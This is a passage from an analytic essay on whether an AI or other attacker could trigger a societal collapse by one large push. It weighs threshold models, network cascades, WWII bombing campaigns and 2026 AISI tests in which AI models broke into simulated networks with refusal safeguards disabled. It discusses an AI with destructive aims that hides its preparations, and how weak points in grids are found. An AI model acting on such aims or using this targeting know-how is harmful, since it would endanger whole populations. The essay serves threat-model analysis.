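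If this explanation is right, the historical record is weaker evidence against the trigger argument, but a push may have to be very large. Bostrom considers a world in which five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, and thinks most cities might escape destruction. If the same effort produced a weapon that could kill billions in a single use, he would expect civilisation to last only a few years.

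Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated only if at least 15 percent of the world's population dies, which would now be more than 1.2 billion people, or if global economic output falls by more than half for over a decade. Like a recipe for ruin, a weapon that could do this would endanger even a robust society, so his argument is not evidence that societies are fragile.

How much the record counts against the trigger argument depends on how many serious attempts there have been. If each attempt has a chance p of causing a collapse, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. If p is 50 percent, two attempts will both fail a quarter of the time, so two failures are weak evidence that p is low. But if p is 1 percent, 300 attempts will all fail only about 5 percent of the time, so 300 failures would suggest that p is even lower. Few attackers have had both the wish and the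 means to cause a collapse, so the history of terrorism is weak evidence that p is low. The evidence is much stronger if wars and natural disasters count as attempts, as they should if a push needs no plan.

### What survivors can observe

Defenders can also argue that the record is biased, because survivors can only observe histories without a final collapse. If an earlier disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to count it. Suppose a researcher gives equal probability to two hypotheses. On one, humanity is fragile and had a 50 percent chance of surviving the past century. On the other, it is robust and had a 99 percent chance. If the researcher treats survival as ordinary evidence, the probability that humanity is fragile falls from 50 percent to

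0.5 / (0.5 + 0.99)

or about 34 percent. But anyone able to ask the question will find that humanity has survived, whichever hypothesis is true. Some philosophers conclude that survival should not change the researcher's mind at all, while others think it is still evidence.

This reply works much better for extinction than for collapse. A collapse leaves survivors, who would know they had lost the electricity, hospitals and governments their grandparents had. People have recorded the fall of many societies, including indigenous civilisations in the Americas, which Bostrom cites as victims of inventions made elsewhere. A collapse that left few survivors might go largely unstudied, but this bias can't explain why terrorists have never caused a lasting collapse in a rich country.

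Survivors can also count near misses. If disasters often killed everyone, we would expect other disasters to have killed most people but left some alive. A long record with few such disasters is therefore evidence of robustness, even if survival itself proves nothing.

### What greater intelligence would add

If attackers have failed mainly because they lacked the means, greater intelligence could help them acquire those means. Designing a weapon or breaking into a computer network doesn't require forecasting a society's distant future, and an attacker can test much of the work along the way. Even Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at hacking. So an AI might be able to give a much larger push than people can, even if it could forecast no further ahead.

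Intelligence may help less with persuasion and concealment. An AI hiding a long project would need to anticipate the reactions of many people, who would change their behaviour once they became suspicious. A sudden push would require less secrecy than the long projects in some of the RAND scenarios, but the attacker would still have to hide its preparations.

AI could also give more people access to dangerous means. The Los Angeles Times column argues that the humans behind AI systems deserve more concern than the systems themselves. An AI that gave expert help to anyone who asked would increase N in the calculation above, which could be dangerous even if no AI had destructive aims.

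This calculation assumes that motives vary independently from person to person, so it would not carry over to an AI with destructive aims of its own, because copies of a single model may share the same motives. Suppose there is one chance in a million that a model has a destructive aim, and its developer runs a million identical copies. The chance that at least one copy has the aim is still one in a million, rather than the 63 percent it would be if their motives were independent, but if one copy has the aim, all of them do. No terrorist group has ever had a million skilled members, so the past failures of such groups are a poor guide to what such an AI could do.

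How much more capable an AI would have to be than past attackers depends on the minimal critical shock, the smallest shock that would trigger a collapse. Failed pushes give only a lower limit for its size, so a society that recovered from the largest of them may have been close to collapse or far from it.

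## Leaving a stable state compared with choosing where to land

Mathematicians can calculate the minimal critical shock for simple systems, though nobody knows it for a whole society. For simple systems, they can also compare what an attacker must know to drive the system out of its present state with what the attacker must know to choose where it ends up.

### A model with one threshold

One of the simplest models with a threshold has a single variable, x, for how well a system is working, and a fixed number, r, for how favourable its circumstances are. The variable changes at the rate

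dx/dt = r − x²

If r is positive, x stops changing at two values, √r and −√r. Between them, x² is smaller than r, so x rises towards √r. Above √r, x² is larger than r, so x falls towards √r. This makes √r the stable state. Below −√r, x² is also larger than r, so x keeps falling, faster and faster. The threshold is therefore −√r, and the basin of attraction is everything above it.

An attacker must push x down by more than 2√r to move it from √r past −√r. With r = 1, a push of 1.9 takes x to −0.9, and it returns to 1, but a push of 2.1 takes x to −1.1, and it never returns.

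The attacker needs to know which direction to push and how hard. An upward push fails however large it is. But the attacker doesn't need to know what path x will follow after crossing the threshold. Changing the equation for values well below −√r, for example by adding another stable state there, would leave the required push at just over 2√r. So premise 3 of the trigger argument is exactly true for this model.

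The required push shrinks as circumstances worsen and r falls. It is 2 when r = 1, 1 when r = 0.25, and 0.2 when r = 0.01. The tipping point is at r = 0, where the stable state and the threshold meet and the slightest downward push is enough. An attacker could therefore wait for a crisis, or wear the system down before pushing.

A push that barely crosses the threshold is easy to undo at first. With r = 1, a push of 2.001 leaves x at −1.001, and a quick push back up of slightly more than 0.001 will save the system. After about 2.3 units of time, x has fallen to −1.1, and saving the system takes a push a hundred times larger. An attacker that plans to do nothing afterwards therefore has reason to push well past the threshold.

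The calculation also treats the push as instantaneous. If the attacker instead applies a steady downward force F, x changes at the rate r − F − x². With r = 1 and F = 2, x takes about 1.57 units of time to reach the threshold. Force multiplied by time is then about 3.14, compared with 2 for a sudden push, because the system's own dynamics push x back up while the force is applied. A force of 1 or less never moves x to the threshold, however long it lasts.

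### Measuring the minimal critical shock

Real systems have many variables, so a push can go in many directions. Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2025), in *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems*, give a definition that covers this case. Let A be the stable state, which may be a single point, a repeating cycle or a chaotic pattern, and let B be its basin. The minimal critical shock is

s = inf ‖a − b‖, for a in A and b outside B

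Here ‖a − b‖ is the distance between two conditions of the system, a and b, and inf is the smallest value this distance reaches or approaches. Morr and colleagues count only disturbances that have some probability of happening. If none of these leads out of the basin, the minimal critical shock is infinite.

*Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths, 2015) had earlier defined a "stability threshold" as the shortest distance from the stable state to the edge of its basin. In the one-variable model, the stability threshold and the minimal critical shock are both 2√r. If the attacker can push x only upwards, for example, the stability threshold is still 2√r, but the minimal critical shock is infinite. The size of a sufficient push therefore depends partly on which pushes the attacker can make.

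Morr and colleagues also define a maximal non-critical shock, the largest disturbance from which the system could still return. An attacker that doesn't know where to push can be sure of success only with a larger push. In the one-variable model, no push is large enough to guarantee success, because x returns however high it is pushed.

To estimate the minimal critical shock, Morr and colleagues simulate the system from many random starting conditions and record which stable state it reaches from each. The estimate is the distance from A to the nearest starting condition that doesn't lead back to A. It is usually somewhat too high because a random sample will miss the nearest such point. They used 100,000 starting conditions for every setting of models with only two or three variables, and they expect the computation required to rise drastically as variables are added.

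One model describes the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, which carries warm, salty water north, using only the saltiness of the northern and tropical Atlantic. The model has two stable states: the circulation is strong in one and weak or reversed in the other. As more fresh water flows into the North Atlantic, the range of starting conditions that lead to the strong state shrinks until that state disappears.

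The method of Klinshov and colleagues needs fewer simulations. It moves outwards from the stable state until the system no longer returns, which locates a point on the edge of the basin. It then follows the edge towards the stable state until it can get no closer. Repeating this from different starting points reveals other places where the edge comes close. The nearest place found gives the size and direction of the weakest fatal push.

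That direction can change with circumstances. Klinshov and colleagues applied their method to a driven pendulum, which engineers use as a simple model of a generator in a power grid. The weakest fatal push was in the positive direction when the driving force was below about 0.15, in the model's units, and in the negative direction above that, so an attacker relying on an old analysis could push the wrong way.

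Knowing the direction matters more as the number of variables grows. If σ is the stability threshold and q is the size of a push only slightly larger than σ, the chance that a push in a random direction succeeds is roughly proportional to

(q − σ)^((N − 1)/2)

where N is the number of variables. Doubling the excess q − σ doubles the chance of success if there are three variables, but multiplies it by about a thousand if there are 21. In a system with many variables, a random push barely above the threshold will therefore almost always fail, while a well-aimed push of the same size can succeed.

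Both methods need a model good enough to show whether the system would return from a given condition, which requires the attacker to know the present basin well, out to its edge. Without such a model, the attacker might look for slow recovery from ordinary disturbances. In the one-variable model, small disturbances die away in a time of about 1/(2√r), which is 0.5 when r = 1 and 5 when r = 0.01, so slower recovery means a smaller push is enough. Morr and colleagues warn that this signal is hard to use on real systems, partly because it reflects only how the system responds close to its stable state.

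### Crossing a threshold without a push

A system can also leave its stable state because its circumstances change. In the one-variable model, the stable state no longer exists if r falls below zero, and x falls without being pushed. An attacker that slowly destroyed a country's reserves would rely on this kind of tipping.

Random noise can have the same effect if many small disturbances add up. We can picture x as a ball in a valley, separated from a cliff by a hill of height (4/3)r^(3/2). The average time before noise carries the ball over the hill grows exponentially with the hill's height. When r falls from 1 to 0.01, the hill becomes a thousand times lower, so a system that could have lasted a very long time may tip soon.

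Finally, circumstances can change too fast for a system to keep up. Suppose the stable state and the threshold both move upwards at speed c. The variable x can follow at a speed of at most r, so if c is greater than r, the threshold eventually overtakes it. The distance between the stable state and the threshold is always 2√r, so an attacker who measured only that distance would overlook this possibility.

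### Predicting where the system lands

If a system has only two stable states, leaving one means ending up in the other. An attacker who can tip the ocean model out of its strong state knows it will settle in the weak one. Choosing where to land becomes a separate problem only if the system has at least three stable states, or if the attacker cares about details within the new state.

Suppose a system in state A could move to state C or state D. A push that takes it to C also takes it out of A, so the smallest push to C can't be smaller than the minimal critical shock. It may be the same size if C's basin lies just across the nearest part of the edge of A's basin. Klinshov and colleagues suggest using their method to find the best push from one chosen state to another. Where basins have smooth edges, finding a push that lands the system in a particular state is a harder version of the same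 calculation, and an attacker with a good model might be able to do it.

The edges may not be smooth. An iron pendulum swinging above three magnets slows through friction until it rests over one of them. If we colour each starting position by the magnet where the pendulum stops, some regions are a single colour, but in others the three colours mix in finer and finer patterns the closer we look. A boundary with detail at every scale is called fractal.

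Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) found a way to measure how much such a boundary limits prediction. Take a starting condition known only to within an error ε. It is uncertain if an error of that size could change the state in which the system ends. The fraction of starting conditions that are uncertain follows the rule

f(ε) ∝ ε^α

where α is the uncertainty exponent. For a smooth boundary α = 1, so halving the error halves the uncertain fraction. For a fractal boundary α is less than 1. To halve the uncertain fraction, a forecaster then has to reduce the error by a factor of 2^(1/α), which is 32 if α = 0.2. Suppose the final state is uncertain for 40 percent of starting conditions. Getting this down to 5 percent takes three halvings, so the measurements must become 32 × 32 × 32, or about 33,000, times more precise.

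The exponent α equals the dimension of the space of possible conditions minus the dimension of the boundary. In an example from *Strong-field gravitational lensing by black holes* (2019), the conditions form a line, which has dimension 1. The boundary is the set left after removing the middle third of the line, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on without end. This set has dimension ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.631, so α is about 0.369. Halving the uncertain fraction therefore takes about 6.5 times the precision.

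In other systems, greater precision helps much less. *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) examines a mathematical model of linked nerve cells, in which reducing the uncertain fraction tenfold takes about 400,000 times the precision (α ≈ 0.18). *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) reports an α of about 0.07 for one setting of the Hénon map, a standard chaotic system with two variables. Halving the uncertain fraction there would take roughly 21,000 times the precision.

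The same work describes Wada basins, in which every boundary point touches at least three basins, so a small error there can send the system to any of several states. Basins can also be riddled, which means every point in the basin has points arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different state. According to *Frustration induced transient chaos, fractal and riddled basins* (2019), the final state is then uncertain even when the starting condition is precisely defined.

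It is unclear how common these boundaries are in the real world. McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) expected fractal boundaries to be common in typical dynamical systems, while Klinshov and colleagues consider smooth ones realistic for many applications. *Classifying basins of attraction using the basin entropy* (2022) points out that the exponent also leaves out important features of the boundary. The exponent describes how quickly uncertainty shrinks as measurements improve, but not how much uncertainty there is to start with. If the complicated part of the boundary is small, an attacker may be able to aim well away from it.

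Fractal edges can also hinder an attacker that only wants to leave the present state. A push that ends close to such an edge may let the system return, and the method of Klinshov and colleagues fails because it needs a smooth edge to follow. Still, leaving A can't be harder than landing in a chosen state C, because any push that reliably takes the system to C also reliably takes it out of A. An attacker that only wants to leave can also ignore the edge between C and D, however complicated it is. This helps less with Wada basins, because a push that ends near that edge could also send the system back to A.

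### Steering with small corrections

So far we have assumed that the attacker pushes the system once and then waits. But a controller that keeps observing and correcting the system can often steer it with very little force. Chaos can even help, because it amplifies small corrections as well as small errors.

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to keep a chaotic system on a chosen cycle by making small adjustments. A chaotic system typically passes close to infinitely many repeating cycles, but it never stays on one because each is unstable. The controller uses records of the system's behaviour, without needing its equations, to select a cycle, then waits until the system comes near it. It then slightly adjusts one of the system's settings so that the next pass falls on a path leading towards the cycle, and makes further small adjustments to keep the system there.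 Later in 1990, experimenters used the method to switch a physical system between two cycles at will.

The controller can choose only among cycles that already exist, because small adjustments won't create very different ones. It also has to wait until the system comes close enough to the chosen cycle, and halving the largest allowed adjustment at least doubles the average wait. Noise can knock the system off the cycle, after which it moves chaotically until it comes close enough for the controller to act again. In tests on the Hénon map, this happened less often when the noise was weaker.

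In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) tested a controller on Edward Lorenz's three-variable model of convection. When plotted, the model's path looks like a butterfly, looping around one wing and then switching unpredictably to the other. The controller was meant to keep the system on one wing, using only noisy measurements of its state.

Every eight time steps, the controller received new measurements and made three forecasts. If any forecast showed a switch, the controller compared a forecast that switched with one that didn't, and used the difference to choose small nudges for the next few steps. Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 trials for each combination of settings, each lasting about 107 loops. With forecasts four loops long, nudges of just over 0.04, or about 3 percent of the typical measurement error, were effective.

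Random nudges didn't work, and the controller rarely succeeded if its forecasts covered less than about 2.5 loops. A switch took about 2.3 loops to develop on average, so the controller probably had to detect it almost as soon as it began to develop. Feedback control reduces the need for long forecasts, but here the forecasts still had to be long enough to show the switch the controller was trying to prevent.

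Later work refined the method and extended it to larger models. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) repeats the butterfly test with a controller that calculates corrections the way weather centres update forecasts. In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) used small nudges to avoid extreme events in a larger weather model that they could only partly observe. In *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026), a machine-learning controller brought an eight-variable version of that model close to its original pattern of behaviour after its driving force changed.

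*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) moved from these small models to a detailed simulation of a tropical cyclone. The controller made a one-hour forecast every hour for 72 hours and chose where to remove water vapour from the air near the sea. It weakened the storm in five of six experiments, failing only in the one that restricted it to the smallest areas. Some of the successful interventions may have needed less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier study of cooling the sea.

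The changes were still substantial, equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by 25 to 50 percent. The controller also used unusually detailed measurements of the storm, covering wind, humidity and temperature at every second grid point in the simulation, and it made its forecasts with the same model that produced the storm. Sawada and colleagues write that they did not aim to show that real cyclones are controllable.

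These experiments are good evidence that people can control a chaotic system without predicting it far ahead, but weaker evidence that an attacker could choose what follows a collapse. In most of them, the controller kept a system in its existing pattern or brought it back, which is what a society's defenders would want to do. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) describes a similar case, in which a controller kept Lorenz's model from falling into an unwanted state. The random disturbances could be as large as 0.080, but the corrections never had to exceed 0.055.

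### What a controller needs after a collapse

Feedback control works because errors grow only until the next measurement. If errors double every day and the controller measures the system daily, the error never exceeds twice the measurement error. The controller can keep this up for years, far beyond the prediction horizon of a single forecast. If it can measure only once every ten days, the error grows about a thousandfold between measurements.

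A collapse could easily cause such gaps. An attacker trying to steer a society would need current information about prices, harvests, troop movements and public opinion, much of which comes from working telephone networks, markets and government offices. It would also need ways to carry out its decisions, such as payments, orders and machines. Without electricity or banks, even an attacker that knew exactly what to do might be unable to do it.

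The controller also has to act in time. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) studied systems that change at least as fast as a controller can measure them, calculate a correction and apply it. They calculated each correction one or more cycles ahead. This works if the system is regular enough to predict over those cycles, but conditions during a collapse may change in ways the controller has never observed.

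Lack of experience would be a further difficulty. Ott and colleagues' method relies on long records of the system moving through its usual pattern. An attacker might have excellent records of a working society but almost none of the society that emerges after the push. It could try to learn as it went, but early mistakes might change where the society settled.

An attacker with its own satellites, power stations and robots would avoid some of these problems, but building this equipment beforehand and protecting it during the collapse would take far more than triggering the collapse. If the attacker could already steer a working society by small corrections, it would have good reason to leave that society's sensors and actuators intact. Feedback control is therefore better as a reply to the ceiling argument than as evidence that an attacker could choose the result of a collapse.

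### Applying small models to societies

The one-variable model has a threshold because its equation makes x² grow faster than x. We could just as easily write

dx/dt = r − x

In this model, x always returns to r no matter how far anyone pushes it, so the minimal critical shock is infinite. Both equations are mathematically valid, and we need evidence about a particular society to judge which one better describes its food supply or public order.

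Defining the minimal critical shock also requires a way to measure distance. This is simple if every variable is the saltiness of water, but a society's condition includes things as different as damaged power lines, unpaid debts and distrust of the police. Somebody has to decide how much distrust counts as much as one damaged line. A different choice can change which shock is the smallest, even though the society is the same.

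Morr and colleagues mainly consider systems whose rules stay fixed, and say that in many other cases researchers would have to check whether the same measures apply. But people change the rules in response to a shock. A government may introduce rationing, and neighbours who barely knew each other may start to share food. These responses can enlarge the basin after the attacker has measured it, though panic and hoarding can shrink it.

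Simulating more variables wouldn't solve this problem. The cyclone simulation has a vast number of variables, but the physical laws for air and water are well known and don't change when someone tries to weaken a storm. People's behavior can change, so a model that described them accurately last year could give the wrong threshold today.

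## Finding the weak point in a real system

An attacker who wanted to push a society over a threshold would first have to decide what to attack. In a system with many parts, a push barely larger than the minimal critical shock works only if the attacker aims it well. Unpredictability protects societies from deliberate collapse, as it does from long-range steering, if aiming requires a long-range forecast, but it protects them much less if a map of the current system is enough.

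### Random failures and targeted attacks

Some simple models, which treat a system as a network of nodes and links as Homer-Dixon did, suggest that a map of the system is enough to find its weak point. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, the links joined nodes at random, so most nodes had roughly four links. The other was scale-free: most nodes had few links, and a small number of hubs had very many. The researchers deleted nodes, either at random or starting with those with the most links, and measured the average length of the shortest route between two nodes.

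Deleting a random 5 percent of the scale-free network made no difference, because nearly all the deleted nodes had few connections. Deleting the best-connected 5 percent doubled the average route length, and the network broke into small fragments once about 18 percent were gone. The results were similar for a map of the internet at that time, which had 6,209 nodes. Deleting a random 2.5 percent had no effect, but deleting the best-connected 2.5 percent more than tripled the average route length. In the network without hubs, the choice of targets barely affected route length.

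An attacker could apply this result without forecasting anything, since counting links takes only a current map. But longer routes are a weak measure of harm, because a message that passes through ten computers instead of five still arrives. The model also leaves out repairs and new links built to replace lost ones.

### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need communications to control them, and communications need power. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied what happens when each node in network A depends on one node in network B, and vice versa. Random failures first remove some nodes from A. Their partners in B then fail, which cuts other nodes off from the main body of B. The model counts these as failed too, so their partners in A also fail, and the cascade passes back and forth until no more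 nodes fail.

Suppose that both networks have random links, with an average of k per node, and that a fraction p of the nodes in A survives the first failure. Let P be the fraction still working at the end. A node counts as working only if it escaped the first failure and belongs to the main cluster in both networks, so the equations reduce to

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

For a single network, the bracket is not squared. Squaring it makes the collapse sudden. When P is tiny, the right-hand side for a single network is about pkP, so a small cluster can hold together as long as pk is greater than 1. With the square, it is about pk²P², which is far smaller than P, so a small cluster can't sustain itself. The survivors therefore form a large cluster or none at all.

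With an average of four links per node, a single network keeps a main cluster until random failures have removed 75 percent of its nodes. The linked pair loses its main cluster after about 39 percent. Just before that point, 31 percent of the nodes still work, and just after it almost none do. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of such models, also describes isolated networks breaking down gradually and interdependent ones collapsing abruptly.

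This result supports the claim that tightly linked systems can have thresholds. It does not show that a small disruption can trigger a collapse, because 39 percent of a national network is a lot to destroy. In the model, a node also fails as soon as its partner does, whereas many telephone exchanges and hospitals have batteries or generators.

An attacker with an excellent map of one network could also misjudge how fragile it is if they have no map of the networks it depends on. In a single network, hubs protect against random failures. But Buldyrev and colleagues found that in linked networks with the same average number of links per node, random failures are more dangerous when the number of links varies more between nodes. A hub may depend on a poorly connected node in another network, which is easily cut off.

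### Disturbing nodes without destroying them

A node can also cause trouble while it is still running, as when a generator falls out of step with the rest of a grid. In *Multi-node basin stability in complex dynamical networks*, Mitra, Choudhary and colleagues (2016) measured how well a network recovers from such disturbances. They put several nodes into random conditions at once, left the others in their normal state, and simulated what followed. Multi-node basin stability is the fraction of these trials in which the whole network returns to normal.

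One example from Mitra and colleagues was a conceptual model of the British power grid with 120 nodes and 165 lines. Half the nodes, chosen at random, produced power and the other half consumed it, and all the lines had the same capacity. The chance of recovery fell quickly as the number of disturbed nodes rose to about 12, then more slowly. It dropped below one in a thousand at 70 nodes. Mitra and colleagues chose that probability as the cut-off for a critical number, so a different cut-off would give a different number.

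These figures are averages over random sets of nodes, and Mitra and colleagues point out that a targeted attack might need far fewer nodes. But finding the best targets could require a huge search. There are about 10^16 ways to choose 12 nodes out of 120, and testing them all at a thousandth of a second each would take more than 300,000 years.

An attacker would need a shortcut, but looking for hubs, the nodes with the most links, fails in this model. The correlation between a node's number of links and the grid's chance of recovering from a disturbance at that node was only 0.061, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

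Hubs matter much more in a star-shaped network. In *Identifying nodal properties that are crucial for the dynamical robustness*, Rungta, Meena and Sinha (2018) modelled one hub linked to 99 outer nodes, with two stable states for every node. Flipping the hub alone pulled all the other nodes into the wrong state, yet the network recovered after they flipped 90 outer nodes. Each node in the model moves towards the average of its neighbours. An outer node's only neighbour is the hub, while the hub averages over all 99 outer nodes, so a single outer node hardly affects it.

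Even in a star network, an attacker would need to know how the nodes behave as well as how they are linked. *Resilience of networks of multi-stable chaotic systems to targetted attacks* (Meena, Rungta and Sinha, 2019) examined nodes with more complicated behaviour. When the nodes followed regular cycles, the network almost always recovered from disturbances to 80 percent of the outer nodes. When the nodes behaved chaotically, disturbing about 10 percent of the outer nodes could stop the network recovering, even though the links were the same.

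### Why a map of the links can mislead

Power grids are a good test of how much a map leaves out, because engineers know the physical laws that govern them. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) compares topological measures, which use only the pattern of links, with a model of how electricity flows. Hines and colleagues simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern United States grid and in a standard test network. They removed up to ten nodes from each, either at random or in an order based on features such as a node's number of links or the power passing through it.

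One topological measure was connectivity loss, the average share of power stations that a node can no longer reach. The other was average route length, as in the study by Albert and colleagues. The flow model calculated how much demand would go unmet after the cascade ended.

Targeted attacks did more damage on average than random failures by all three measures. In the flow model, removing ten random nodes cut off 20 percent of demand, while the most damaging strategy cut off 72 percent. But connectivity loss was a poor predictor of the size of any particular blackout. The correlation between them was 0.477, so connectivity loss accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size. Many failures that reduced connectivity by under 10 percent caused very large blackouts. The most damaging strategy was also different for each measure.

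Topological measures can fail in this way because electricity takes every available route through a network at once, with less flowing along routes that oppose it more strongly. Suppose a power station sends 300 megawatts to a city along two routes, and the second opposes the flow twice as strongly as the first. The first then carries 200 megawatts and the second 100. If the first fails, the second has to carry all 300. If its limit is 250, protective equipment disconnects it, and the city loses all its power. Yet a map drawn after the first route failed would show the station still connected to the city, so connectivity loss would be zero.

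Many topological models of cascades also assume that a failed node's load passes to its nearest neighbours. In a real grid, the load may move to distant lines, and a neighbour may carry nothing. This matters for choosing targets. Two earlier studies using similar data disagreed about whether attacks on nodes that carry little power do disproportionate damage. In simulations by Hines and colleagues, such attacks cut off only 5 percent of demand on average, less than random failures did.

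An attacker would therefore need to know the flows and the equipment's limits as well as the links, and the flows change through the day. Even the flow model greatly simplifies how operators respond. But a grid cascade usually ends within hours, which makes it much easier to predict than a society's politics ten years ahead. An attacker also wouldn't need to find the best target, since the most damaging of a few simple strategies more than tripled the average blackout.

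### The industrial web

An economy is harder to model than a power grid, because no physical law fixes how a factory responds when a supplier fails. Military planners still tried to find the weak points of whole economies before and during the Second World War. In the 1930s, instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School, the American army's school for air officers, taught that modern industry was an "industrial web" whose parts depended on one another so closely that bombers could halt an economy by destroying a few key industries. In one of their examples, a 1936 flood in Pittsburgh held up aircraft production across the country by closing a factory that made propeller springs.

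The planners disagreed about which industries mattered most. The American air plan of August 1941 gave priority to electric power, transport and oil, along with the German air force. In March 1943, a committee of analysts put ball bearings near the top of its list and electric power much further down. Bearings looked like an ideal target because aircraft, tanks and most other machines with moving parts needed them, and about half of Germany's supply came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt.

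American bombers attacked Schweinfurt on 17 August 1943 and lost 36 aircraft there. The plants' output in September was 35 percent of its level before the raid. A second raid, on 14 October, did severe damage again, but German fighters and anti-aircraft guns destroyed about 60 bombers. The Americans could not sustain such losses, so they suspended unescorted deep raids and did not return to Schweinfurt for four months.

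The American government later set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey to study what the bombing had achieved. Its staff of more than a thousand had access to captured records and could question German officials. The survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) found no evidence that the attacks on ball bearings had measurably affected essential war production. Manufacturers had large stocks, and engineers redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearing. The bombs had damaged buildings more than the machines inside them, and managers moved some of the work elsewhere. By the autumn of 1944, bearing output had returned to its earlier level.

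Other industries recovered in similar ways. In *Bombs Away* (American Heritage, 2024), a former member of the Survey recalls that Germany reorganised its aircraft industry after the attacks of 1944 and soon produced many more aircraft. Raids on Hamburg even helped the shipyards find workers, because people who had lost jobs in shops, banks and restaurants became available.

The planners were right that German industry depended on bearings and that Schweinfurt made many of them. But they overlooked the stocks, substitutes and spare capacity that could keep the factories running. A map of suppliers and customers would not have shown these, and some did not exist until people improvised them.

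Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, later gave a different explanation for why two destructive raids on what looked like a vital point did not halt the economy. He claimed that repeated attacks on all the bearing plants at once would have stopped arms production within months. If he was right, the planners had chosen a good target but had not attacked it persistently enough. Nobody can test this, and Speer was describing a crisis he took credit for solving.

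### Oil and transport, 1944–45

The Allies did much more damage when they attacked the same industries repeatedly. In May 1944, American bombers began a sustained campaign against the plants that made synthetic fuel from coal, and British bombers soon joined them. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, these plants had averaged 316,000 tons a month before the attacks. Output fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 tons in September. Aviation fuel production fell by an even larger proportion, from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 tons in September, which left many German aircraft without enough fuel to fly.

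The Germans put hundreds of thousands of people to work on repairs, so no single raid was enough. The Allies used aerial photographs and decoded German messages to follow the repairs, then bombed plants again as they came back into use. At Leuna, one of the largest plants, workers restored some production within about ten days of the first attack. Keeping it down took 22 attacks and more than 6,500 bomber flights over almost a year.

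The campaign against transport worked similarly. From September 1944, the Allies intensified their attacks on the German railways and canals that carried the coal powering most of German industry. Weekly wagon loadings on the railways fell from about 900,000 in mid-August to 550,000 by late December and 214,000 by early March 1945. The Survey judged these attacks the most important single cause of Germany's final economic collapse. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Was Decisive* (2009) takes its title from the Survey's overall verdict on the air war.

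The evidence for that verdict is hard to separate from the effects of the ground war. Soviet forces seized the Romanian oilfields in August 1944, and Allied armies were advancing on Germany from both sides. The bombing also took enormous resources, with British and American aircraft dropping about 2.7 million tons of bombs over the whole war in Europe. An attacker with fewer bombers or less support from armies might have failed.

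These campaigns partly support the trigger argument, because the Allies wrecked an industrial economy without forecasting how each factory, railway or ministry would respond. But they did it through months of feedback control. The trigger argument proposes a single push followed by waiting, which looks much more like Schweinfurt, where four months without attacks gave the Germans time to recover.

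Even with years of experience and large intelligence staffs, the Allies found it hard to choose targets. In early 1944, their commanders were still arguing about whether to concentrate on oil or railways. They also left the German electricity system largely alone, partly because they thought operators could reroute power around any damage. The Survey concluded that the system had actually been vulnerable throughout the war. Nobody tested that conclusion by bombing the system, but it suggests that the planners had missed a weak point in electricity as well as overestimating another.

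### What AI changes

By 2026, AI models could find weak points in some computer networks without human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, tests this on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attacks. In one range, The Last Ones, taking over a company's network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it in April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

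The results soon improved. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower includes the kind of technology that controls industrial equipment.

Neither range had anyone defending it, and in both the attacker started with access. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

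Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of reliability under the test's conditions. A model with a 78 percent success rate would succeed in all twelve runs only about one time in twenty. The models also had to work out how to attack the network as they went. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

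The conditions favoured the attacker. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests, and some of the network's protections were off or out of date. The network was small and had no real users. A mistake in its setup also let the models start with more access than AISI had intended, though without login details.

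Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

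### From a break-in to a collapse

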